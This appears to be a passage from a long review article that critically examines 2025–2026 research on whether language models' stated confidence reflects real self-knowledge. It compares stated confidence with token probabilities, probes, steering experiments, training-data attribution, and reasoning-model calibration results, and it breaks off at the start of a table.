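Supplied answers might be unlike anything a model would write for itself. Xia and colleagues, who also ran the simulation of confidence based only on difficulty, avoided this by sampling ten answers to each question from the model. GPT-4o sorted them into groups with the same meaning. Let D(A, B) be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer in group A and one in group B. Sensitivity is then the average over questions of

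|D(largest group, smallest group) − D(largest group, largest group)|.

A model that gives the same confidence to every answer scores 0. Random numbers don't, because their averages differ by chance, so the study used them as a baseline. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, gives results for nine models, five of them small:

| Model | Sensitivity of stated confidence | Random numbers | P(True) |
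|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.039 | 0.091 | 0.266 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.013 | 0.101 | 0.140 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.214 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.024 | 0.096 | 0.178 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.312 |

In all five models, stated confidence responded less to a change of meaning than random numbers would have. A low score isn't always a fault, because two different answers can deserve the same confidence, as when the model has no information about which is right. But P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is true (last column), changed 4 to 11 times as much as stated confidence did. The models therefore did process the difference between their answers, but their stated confidence reflected little of it.

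Model size explains only part of this. GPT-4o (0.105), Mistral Large 123B (0.119) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.150) all scored above the random baseline. Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.026, lower than the 14B and 32B Qwen models.

### Rewording the request

In the same study, Xia and colleagues kept the answer fixed and varied the request for confidence in seven ways. Three versions changed the scale, others replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered a list of phrases instead of a number. They converted every reply to a number between 0 and 1 and calculated the standard deviation for each answer.

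OLMo 2 7B's confidence in a fixed answer depended heavily on how it was asked for. The variation averaged 0.25, close to the 0.27 that random numbers would give. The average was 0.13 for OLMo 2 13B. For the other three small models it was between 0.07 and 0.08, about the same as for the four large ones (0.05 to 0.09). Some of the variation comes from the format, since models of up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble when the confidence phrases appeared as lettered options.

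OLMo 2 32B's stated confidence was among the steadier of the small models, but its AUROC was 0.506, about chance level (0.5). Its confidence varied little across requests or across answers, which is consistent with a habit of giving similar numbers whatever the answer.

Rewording the prompt can also stop a model from stating its confidence. When Karmakar and Chatterjee made a superficial change to the prompt for Mistral 7B, the share of replies with a readable confidence fell to 0.2% on film reviews, 0.6% on news topics and 4.6% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

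### When token probability looks better, and when it looks worse

If stated confidence depends so little on the answer, token probability might be a better guide. Published comparisons of the two have conflicting results. Kim and Kang found that this is partly because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it, and researchers don't all use the same text.

They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and recalculated the token score in different contexts. Their score adjusts for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

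(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The table shows averages over the five models and four question sets.

| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| The question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| The question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.56 | 0.72 |
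| The original prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70 throughout, since nothing about it had changed. Stated confidence looked clearly better at ranking answers than token probabilities read after the bare question, but clearly worse than those read in the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this kind of reversal was larger than chance could explain.

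Most of the difference comes from the instruction to answer briefly. Given only the question, a model may well begin with a full sentence, which would make a two-word answer improbable whether or not it is right. That would explain why the score is so low and ranks answers so badly, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

Calibration comparisons also reversed, for a different reason. The token score was usually below the model's accuracy after the bare question and always above it in the original prompt, so the context with better calibration depended on how accurate the model was. The original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 cases where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the cases where it was below 50%.

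The shifts were at least as large in Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters as in smaller models. They mostly disappeared when models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, and which signal ranked answers better then never changed. Karmakar and Chatterjee found, using lettered options, that token probabilities were far better calibrated than stated confidence on MMLU-Pro, so this objection applies less to their finding.

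When deciding which of a model's answers to trust, it is natural to use the token probability from the prompt that produced the answer. Measured this way, token probability did better than stated confidence (0.757 to 0.702). So in free-text answers from models of this size, stated confidence usually leaves out some information that the model's token probabilities contain.

### Tracing a number back to training text

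If the number doesn't come from examining the answer, it could come from text in which people express confidence, as the sceptic says. Ulmer and colleagues compared how often phrases occur in books, newspapers and model replies, but such a comparison can only suggest this. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to identify the training examples behind particular numbers. Their method, TracVC, needs access to the training data, so they used the open OLMo models and a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose later training data is public.

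The model answers each question and then states a probability. TracVC searches the training data for ten "content-related" examples, which share words with the question and answer, and ten "confidence-related" examples, which share words with the request for confidence and the stated probability.

The next step estimates how much each example influenced the number. During training, a model computes a gradient for each example, which gives the direction in which to adjust its parameters to make that text more probable. TracVC computes one gradient for the training example d and another for the text containing the question, answer, request and stated confidence. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

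influence(d) = (g_d · g_c) / (‖g_d‖ ‖g_c‖)

A score near 1 means that training on the example would also have made the model more likely to produce this text with this number, while a score near 0 means it would have made little difference. For speed, the method uses only the gradient for the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each input token.

Finally, TracVC compares every content-related example with every confidence-related one, which gives 100 pairs per question. It divides the number of pairs in which the content-related example had more influence by the number in which the confidence-related example did. A ratio above 1 means that content-related text had more influence.

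| Model | First training stage | Later training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

A ratio of 0.78 means that confidence-related examples won about 56% of the pairs, and 1.42 means about 41%. These examples won most pairs only in the 13-billion-parameter model. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth conclude that this model may imitate expressions of certainty, and that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They suggest that a larger model may pick up superficial patterns more easily, but that is a guess based on only three OLMo models from two generations. If the influence of these examples did show imitation, the same data would count against imitation in the two smaller models, which the sceptic has most reason to doubt.

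One weakness in the inference is that the score is supposed to explain the stated confidence, but removing that confidence from the calculation barely changed the ratios, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo 2 13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo 2 7B. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth take this as a sign that the method is robust. The small change also suggests that the ratio mostly reflects the question, the answer and the request, and does little to explain why the model wrote 90 instead of 60.

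A stated confidence can carry information about the model's answer even if confidence-related training text influenced it. A model that could judge its own reliability very well would still have to learn from such text what a request for a probability means and what a reply looks like. Influence from text related to the question's content is just as ambiguous, because a model could use that text to recognise a familiar topic without assessing its answer.

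The result also depends on how the scores are summarized. For OLMo 2 13B, the most influential example was confidence-related for more than half of the questions, but the ten content-related examples had a higher average score than the ten confidence-related ones. The search covers only examples with matching words, and nobody retrained a model without the supposedly influential examples to see whether its numbers changed. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth call the method an initial step and warn that individual influence scores can be noisy.

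### What an outsider can predict

A number that doesn't depend on the answer could still reflect self-knowledge, as with the model that gives low confidence on multiplication because it is bad at it. To check for self-knowledge, the number should be compared with the predictions of an outsider that sees only the text. Xia and colleagues tested one such outsider among their alternatives to stated confidence, a classifier built on BERT, a much older and smaller language model. They trained it on questions, a model's answers and labels showing which answers were right, then had it predict the same model's mistakes on new questions.

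| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | P(True) | Outside classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The classifier predicted every small model's errors better than the model's own stated confidence did. It relied mostly on the question, since its scores were also less sensitive to a change of answer than random numbers would be. Differences in difficulty between the four question sets probably helped it. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception among the larger models, because its stated confidence predicted errors better than the classifier did, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.70.

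This is a poor result for stated confidence, but it doesn't prove that the numbers reflect no self-knowledge. The classifier learned from thousands of marked answers, while the model had no such feedback about itself. Stated confidence can also be the weaker predictor and still contain information that the classifier misses. A fairer test would add the model's stated confidence to the classifier's inputs and see whether its predictions improved.

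P(True) did about as well as the classifier, so small models can usefully assess their own answers by judging them true or false. The outsider reached nearly the same score without inside information, so this result doesn't show whether the models use any.

In Kim and Kang's experiment, models gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions, although nothing in the prompt identified the source. Each model's wrong answers could also be shown to the other models, so it is unlikely that the gap arose because a model's own mistakes looked more plausible to every model. The stated confidence apparently depended in part on the model's own answer. This dependence makes the number less useful for catching errors, because it raises confidence in the wrong answers the model is inclined to give.

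Experiments on self-prediction in other areas don't settle this question. Binder and colleagues measured how well a model predicts its own behaviour in general, but a model could predict what it will say without being able to predict whether it will be right. "Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" reached the conclusion in its title, but it concerns knowledge of language rather than the reliability of factual answers.

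A cleaner comparison would start with two identical models and teach new facts to only one. The questions would look just as hard to an outsider as before, so if the taught model's confidence rose only on the questions it had learned to answer, the rise would have to come from the model's own state. Its confidence would also have to stay low when someone supplied a plausible wrong answer to one of those questions. Otherwise, it might only be recognizing a familiar topic.

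### When a judgement of plausibility is enough

A defender of stated confidence can reply that users don't need the model to have self-knowledge, as model C showed. The AUROC of 0.70 in Kim and Kang's experiment suggests that small models' stated confidence can also help someone who has a mixture of easy and hard questions.

The number helps much less in choosing between two answers to the same question. Suppose a user shows a small model a correct answer and another model's wrong answer, keeps whichever one the model gives higher confidence, and tosses a coin when they tie. At the rates Kim and Kang measured, the user would keep the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number is more useful for rejecting an answer that belongs to a different question, but models seldom make such obvious mistakes.

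A model tends to write the answer it finds most plausible. If it then checks that answer by plausibility alone, it will accept its mistakes for the same reason it made them. This fits the finding that models were as confident in their own wrong answers as in their correct ones.

A threshold chosen for one source of answers may fail for another. If a user accepts answers rated 80% or more, a correct answer that would get 85% in its standard form could get 74% in a less familiar form and be rejected, going by the average difference on TriviaQA. Kim and Kang therefore recommend calibrating the check on answers from the source it will be used for. Calibration can correct the threshold, but it can't make a small model rate the right answer above a plausible wrong one.

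## What happens inside the model before it states a number

Editing a model's input can show what its stated confidence depends on, but not how the model computes the number. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record the computation and change it partway through without changing the input.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in layers. Each token starts as a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds a value to every number in the list. The running totals are called activations, and each token has its own set at each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activations into a probability for every possible next token.

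Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a model's activations at the end of an answer cannot depend on a request that comes afterward.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple formula to predict some property from the activations | The activations contain information about the property |
| Steering | Add a fixed set of numbers to the activations | Moving in that direction changes the output |
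| Patching | Damage the input, then restore the original activations in one place | That place carries enough to bring back some of the behaviour |
| Noising | Replace the activations in one place with an average | The model normally relies on that place |
| Swapping | Copy in the activations from another question | Something in that place transfers between questions |
| Attention blocking | Stop one token from drawing on another | Information normally takes that route |

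To steer a model toward high confidence, researchers usually take its average activations on answers it rated high and subtract its average activations on answers it rated low. They add a multiple α of the difference v to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α steers the model toward low confidence.

### A signal at the end of the answer

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied all six methods to Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained, in order, a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, an instruction to choose one of ten confidence categories, and a final colon. The model wrote its choice after the colon.

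The model might compute its confidence at the final colon, after processing the request for a rating. Or it might compute its confidence as soon as the answer ends and retrieve the result later. The line break after the answer can be used to test these possibilities because it comes before the request. If the model computes its confidence only after the request, shifting the activations at the line break in the direction of confidence should not change the rating.

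Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence as intended, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with the signal forming at the line break and reaching the colon later. Steering had no effect at the token immediately after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

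In the patching test, the researchers took answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced their tokens with averages from other questions. Stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original layer 25 activations at the line break alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

Swapping line-break activations between answers tests whether the line break carries information about confidence or only the answer's content, which would also affect confidence. Stated confidence fell when a high-confidence answer received activations from a low-confidence one, and rose in the opposite case. Swaps between two answers with the same confidence brought in just as much content from another answer but did not produce these shifts.

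Attention-blocking experiments used a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Blocking attention from the colon directly to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed it in about 20%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The signal therefore passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

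These experiments give clearer evidence that the route exists than of how much information it carries. In the longer prompt, hiding the answer from all later tokens changed the chosen category 70% of the time. When only the line break could still attend to the answer, the category changed 40% of the time, so a good deal of information takes other routes. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as the dominant pathway, though not the only one. They also call the assessment automatic. That may be slightly too strong, because the prompt begins by telling the model that it will see a question and its own earlier answer, which could itself lead the model to assess the answer.

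The pattern held for Gemma with a 0–100 scale and on mathematics problems. On MMLU, where Gemma gave mostly high ratings, the swap effect was not statistically significant. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern with weaker steering effects, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.65.

Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, differed in that noising at the line break had no effect, although patching and swapping there worked. This may be because the model stores the same signal in several places, so erasing one copy does little. Probes showed that information about the coming confidence rating built up through the model's written reasoning, and was about as easy to read at the last token of the reasoning as at the line break. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so there was little variation in confidence to explain.

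### What the signal says about correctness

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation". They call it sophisticated mainly because activations explain variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't. Six summaries of each answer's token probabilities, including the average, the lowest value and the value for the first token, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

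These percentages depend partly on how the researchers fit the probe. In another analysis in the same paper, with a different penalty strength for large weights, line-break activations explained about 75% of the variance. In both analyses, stated confidence reflects much more than the token probabilities.

But the extra variance need not be information about whether the answer is right. Write the stated confidence as

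c = t + u,

where t is the part that token probabilities can predict and u is the rest. The 38% is about u. Suppose a model added ten points whenever its answer was the name of a city. Its activations would contain the fact that the answer was a city, so a probe could predict the bonus. The probe would explain more of the variance in stated confidence, yet the bonus would not help anyone find errors.

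In Gemma, average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. This gives some reason to doubt that stated confidence keeps everything in the token probabilities and adds useful information, because it should then have scored higher. It may instead lose some useful information and add some of its own. A direct test would check whether both measures together predict correctness better than token probability alone, which the variance figures can't show.

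### Fit, plausibility and the model's own mistakes

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the extra part of the signal measures how well the answer fits the question. This measure could draw on information stored in the model, or only on how plausible the answer sounds, which any reader can judge.

A later paper, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), helps to distinguish these. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and had it answer again. They measured error detection with d′, calculated like the meta-d′ in Dai and Wang's study but from "yes" and "no" replies.

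When the researchers replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones it had not written, d′ was 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question and 2.57 for plausible ones. For Gemma's own mistakes, d′ was 1.67. Gemma was worse at rejecting wrong answers when they were more plausible, and worst at rejecting its own mistakes, which had been plausible enough for it to write.

Even so, Gemma's verdicts on its own answers were useful. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was right. Rejection was more informative. With 75.5% of Gemma's answers right overall, these rates mean that about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Answering again raised accuracy to 79.2%.

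Kumaran and colleagues present evidence that Gemma uses more than token probabilities when it rejects its own answers. Among wrong answers, stated confidence helped predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.737), while token probability did not (0.481). They also make a weaker argument, that token probabilities alone could not have led the model to reject its answer because it had written the most probable one. This overstates the case, because the most probable answer may have a probability of only 20%, and a rule that rejected such answers would catch some errors.

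A probe on the line-break activations predicted those rejections even better, at 0.958, and Kumaran and colleagues infer that stated confidence leaves out part of a richer internal evaluation. But the comparison favours the probe, because it read activations from the same run that went on to produce the "yes" or "no", whereas the stated confidence came from an earlier run. Both were also predicting the model's verdict rather than whether the answer was correct, and a model that rejected answers for a bad reason would also be predictable from its activations.

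When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was sometimes right. The probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while a combination of stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance (0.475). The probe's result is modest, but it suggests that the activations contain some information about what the model could still recall, and that its stated confidence does not reflect this information. The paper reports the same main findings for Qwen2.5 7B.

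### Confidence and the decision to answer

If the signal matters to the model's behaviour, it should affect more than the number the model writes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues studied whether models use confidence when deciding whether to answer. They tested Gemma 3 27B and three larger models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer.

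Without steering, Gemma declined 28% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steering direction clearly controls whether Gemma answers, but it is less clear that it represents confidence in the answer. It was built by contrasting cases where the best answer had a much higher probability than the "decline" option with cases where the gap was small, so it could just represent the choice between answering and declining.

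The researchers also estimated that 67% of the steering effect came from moving probability away from the "decline" option and toward the real answers. This estimate does little to explain the mechanism, because the model declines exactly when the "decline" option has the highest probability.

Steering Gemma toward low confidence also made it poorly selective about which questions it declined, as it mostly withheld answers that were nearly as accurate as the ones it gave. Under the strongest low-confidence steering, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. By subtraction, the additional answers were right about 51% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

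In all four models, stated confidence helped predict the decision to decline even after controlling for token probability, which was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore seem to act on something that their stated confidence also reflects, whether or not it is accurate. Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered support this reading. They explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59.

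Gemma was poor at following an explicit rule about confidence. When told to decline if its confidence was below a given threshold, it declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%. With that wording, Gemma's decisions did depend on its confidence, but a one-point rise in confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the threshold, instead of the full point it would offset if Gemma followed the rule exactly.

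### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

Many claims that a model "knows" when it is wrong rest on probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w · h + b

The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to examples whose right answers are known. The probe is therefore trained on feedback that the model never had, as was the BERT classifier in Xia and colleagues' study. Activations contain much information about the text, such as its topic and the names in it, so a probe can learn that answers about obscure people are often wrong even if the model has not learned this. The BERT classifier did well without reading any activations, so a probe's success suggests self-knowledge only if the probe outperforms a classifier of that kind.

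A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. In the line-break experiments, Kumaran and colleagues could read both correctness and stated confidence from the token immediately after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect. A probe on that token alone would have made it seem important.

Interventions are stronger evidence, but adding a large artificial direction might change the model's number just by disrupting the model. Kumaran and colleagues confirmed that their altered activations stayed close to the range that ordinary questions produce, and that equally large changes at the neighbouring token had no effect.

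### Separate directions for being right and sounding sure

Probes can still show what information is available for a model to state. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. One prompt asked the model to answer a question, and another asked only how confident it was that it could answer. They fitted one probe to predict the share of 50 attempts that would be right and another to predict the model's stated confidence.

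For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. But the weights of the accuracy and confidence probes were nearly perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them stayed below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs, but the number it states does not reflect it.

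Perpendicular weights alone don't establish that. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together, the covariance between the two probes' predictions is

Cov(w₁ · h, w₂ · h) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂.

If a model had only two activations and they always rose and fell together, a probe that used only the first and a probe that used only the second would have perpendicular weights, but their predictions would match perfectly. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even two random directions are nearly perpendicular.

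Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests with ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence. The accuracy directions explained at most 5.6% of the variance in stated confidence. The most closely matched combinations of the two sets had a correlation of up to 0.40, so the two quantities are somewhat related, but the main finding still holds.

It is less certain what the accuracy probe detected. It read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written an answer, so it could not have been evaluating a written answer. It could have learned which questions are hard, as with model C. If so, these models' advance ratings leave out much of the information about difficulty in their activations.

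Miao and Ungar also steered stated confidence. They added notes to the prompt, such as a warning to be very cautious, to vary the model's rating of the same question, then took the difference in activations between high and low ratings. Steering along this difference moved Llama's average confidence on mathematics from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. Because the question stayed the same, the difference probably captures the effect of being told to sound more or less sure, and there is no reason to expect it to follow accuracy.

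The researchers then combined the two methods. For each question, the accuracy probe set a target and steering pushed the model to write roughly that number. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. But the improved confidence estimate comes from the probe, which they trained on marked answers. Someone with access to the activations could report the probe's estimate and skip the steering.

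Miao and Ungar found that the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed when a single prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. The cosine between them was as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their published prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations before the model wrote either. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the change, though the instruction to solve the problem might have.

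### Two small models that describe images

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) makes a similar claim about models that answer questions about pictures. Ferdous tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, each with about 2 billion parameters, on 100 photographs of food with four possible labels. He also degraded the photographs with blur, glare, low light and other flaws that phone cameras and messaging apps introduce.

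SmolVLM mostly wouldn't state a confidence, giving a readable number in only one of five trial attempts. Qwen2-VL stated an average of 87% to 90% in every condition. Its average token probability seemed far better at picking out errors, but the number of errors behind each figure matters:

| Photographs | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
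| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Heavy compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

On undamaged photographs, an AUROC of 0.92 means only that the single wrong answer ranked below 92% of the right ones. Ferdous gives a confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.97, but he calculated it by resampling the same 100 answers, which can't show how a different mistake would have ranked. The middle rows are more persuasive because token probability did better in all of them, although they all use the same photographs and may share some errors.

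Token probability lost its advantage in severe low light, the only condition with many errors. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, close to guessing, while its average token probability fell by less than 6 points and its stated confidence by 3. The title's claim that small models know when they are wrong therefore holds for occasional mistakes on fairly clear photographs, but not for photographs in severe low light. SmolVLM's token probability failed in the same way, with an AUROC of 0.54.

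### Components that push confidence up

If the model contains useful information but the number it states is still too high, something in the model must be raising that number. *Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the parts that do this in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. It took each model's average preference for high numbers, such as 85 and 90, just before the model wrote its confidence, and subtracted its average preference for low numbers, such as 10 and 15, at the same point.

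The researchers chose cases where the model was confidently wrong and where substituting the correct answer sharply lowered its preference for high numbers. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Keeping only 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of them, preserved most of the effect. Removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The components that mattered were mainly in the middle and later layers, and most were the same for trivia, exam questions and search queries.

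This explanation is limited because the study used only cases where the model preferred its own wrong answer to the correct one. The components may therefore favour whatever answer the model gave, which would fit the study's earlier finding that confidence fell by a similar amount whether the replacement answer was right or wrong.

Replacing the output of the ten most important components with a fixed average improved calibration a great deal. On trivia, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. But a model that was right 20% of the time and wrote 20% beside every answer would score almost the same, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. So these two measures can't show whether the altered model still distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

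Steering the same components more gently gave Llama a higher ECE of 0.063 but a lower Brier score of 0.146. This combination suggests that the gentler method preserved some distinctions between answers that the fixed average had removed. Both methods apply the same change to every answer, so they correct a general tendency to write high numbers, much as recalibration does from outside the model, but add no information about any particular answer. Steering also reduced Qwen2.5 7B's ECE on trivia from 0.647 to 0.068.

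### Doubt in words and doubt in numbers

A model may also express doubt more readily in words than in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3 4B short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the reader learns only that it isn't in the white one. A careful reader would say that the pencil might be in the blue box if asked whether it is there.

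The model responded in three forms: a sentence that could contain a word such as "might", an answer that could be "I don't know", and a rating from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). In the 300 stories that left the matter open, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in sentences, 27% when it could say that it didn't know, and 80% in ratings, even though a 4 counted as uncertain. However, the model had to give its rating without first answering the question, so that request may have been harder to interpret than the other two.

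Mazzaccara and colleagues then searched for the source of the doubt using a transcoder, a separate network that imitates part of the model but breaks its computation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small group of features that pushed the model toward words such as "might" and "could", but no comparable group that pushed it toward certainty. When they suppressed the 20 strongest uncertainty features, the model stopped expressing doubt, even in stories where it had done so correctly, but suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features left its certainty intact. They conclude that the model is certain by default and that doubt requires an active signal to override this.

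Strengthening the uncertainty features had very different effects on the three kinds of error:

| Form of response | Errors before | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The features that make this model write "might" also make it more likely to answer that it doesn't know, but they have almost no influence on its numerical confidence rating. One possible reason is that the model gave the rating 5 an average probability of 0.95 in the cases it got wrong, so a moderate change to these features could not change the rating. Another is that ratings depend on different features, which the search could not have found because it was limited to features that affected the choice between words like "is" and "might". Repeating the search with high and low ratings in place of these words would help distinguish the two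 explanations.

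## Whether better reasoning gives better confidence

Training can improve a model's ability to work out an answer without improving its ability to judge whether that answer is right, and vice versa. The sceptic's second premise treats these as one ability, because it says that a model needs reasoning ability to assess its answer and that small models have too little of it.

### Solving and judging

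Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a search, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, so a model too weak to find the factors might still be able to check them. A model that gets a piece of trivia wrong, such as Charles Babbage's birthplace, can't find the mistake by calculating, but it may detect that it was almost as likely to name another city.

Accuracy measures solving and AUROC measures judging. Gemma 3 12B could solve most of Shen's science questions but could barely judge its answers to them. Wang and colleagues separated the two abilities within one model. They trained Qwen3 8B in different ways and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems:

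| Extra training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning on better confidence values | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 |

Rewarding right answers made the model better at solving problems but barely improved its judgement of whether its answers were right. Fine-tuning its confidence improved the judgements it expressed, but didn't help it solve more problems. This fine-tuning may have taught the model to judge its answers, or only to express judgements it could already make. The improvement didn't fully carry over to eight other question sets, most of them factual, where the same fine-tuning cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

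### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on reasoning in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. They told every model to reason step by step, assess its confidence and choose one of ten categories, so the study compares long, trained reasoning with the shorter reasoning that instruction-tuned models write.

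Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models did better in 33 of 36 comparisons, but this count needs some correction. Their main tables give identical figures for Qwen3 32B in thinking mode and another model, QwQ, presumably because of a copying error. They also overlooked a comparison in which the reasoning model had a slightly worse (higher) ECE. Without the Qwen3 comparisons, and with ECE counted throughout, the reasoning models did better in 26 of 30.

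The table shows their results on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions that each have only one reasonable interpretation. The Qwen3 row comes from a separate test, in which the confidence categories had names but no probabilities.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5 → Skywork-OR1 | 51.7% → 47.0% | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
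| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 51.0% → 51.6% | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.600 → 0.710 |

In the first four rows, the reasoning model answers fewer questions correctly but is better calibrated. The improvement must therefore come from stating lower confidence, not from higher accuracy as in many comparisons of model size. Both results in the Qwen3 row come from the same parameters, so differences in training can't explain its improvement.

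The gains in AUROC are less secure than those in ECE. When Yoon and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen with its recommended amount of randomness, its AUROC on NonambigQA averaged 0.716, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.720. Its ECE was still about a third lower than the ordinary model's.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, followed the same kind of model through three types of training. Their ordinary models were Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. The distilled models had the same foundations but learned from worked reasoning, most of it written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The third group had further reinforcement learning on top of distillation. Each cell lists the results in that order:

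| Size and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
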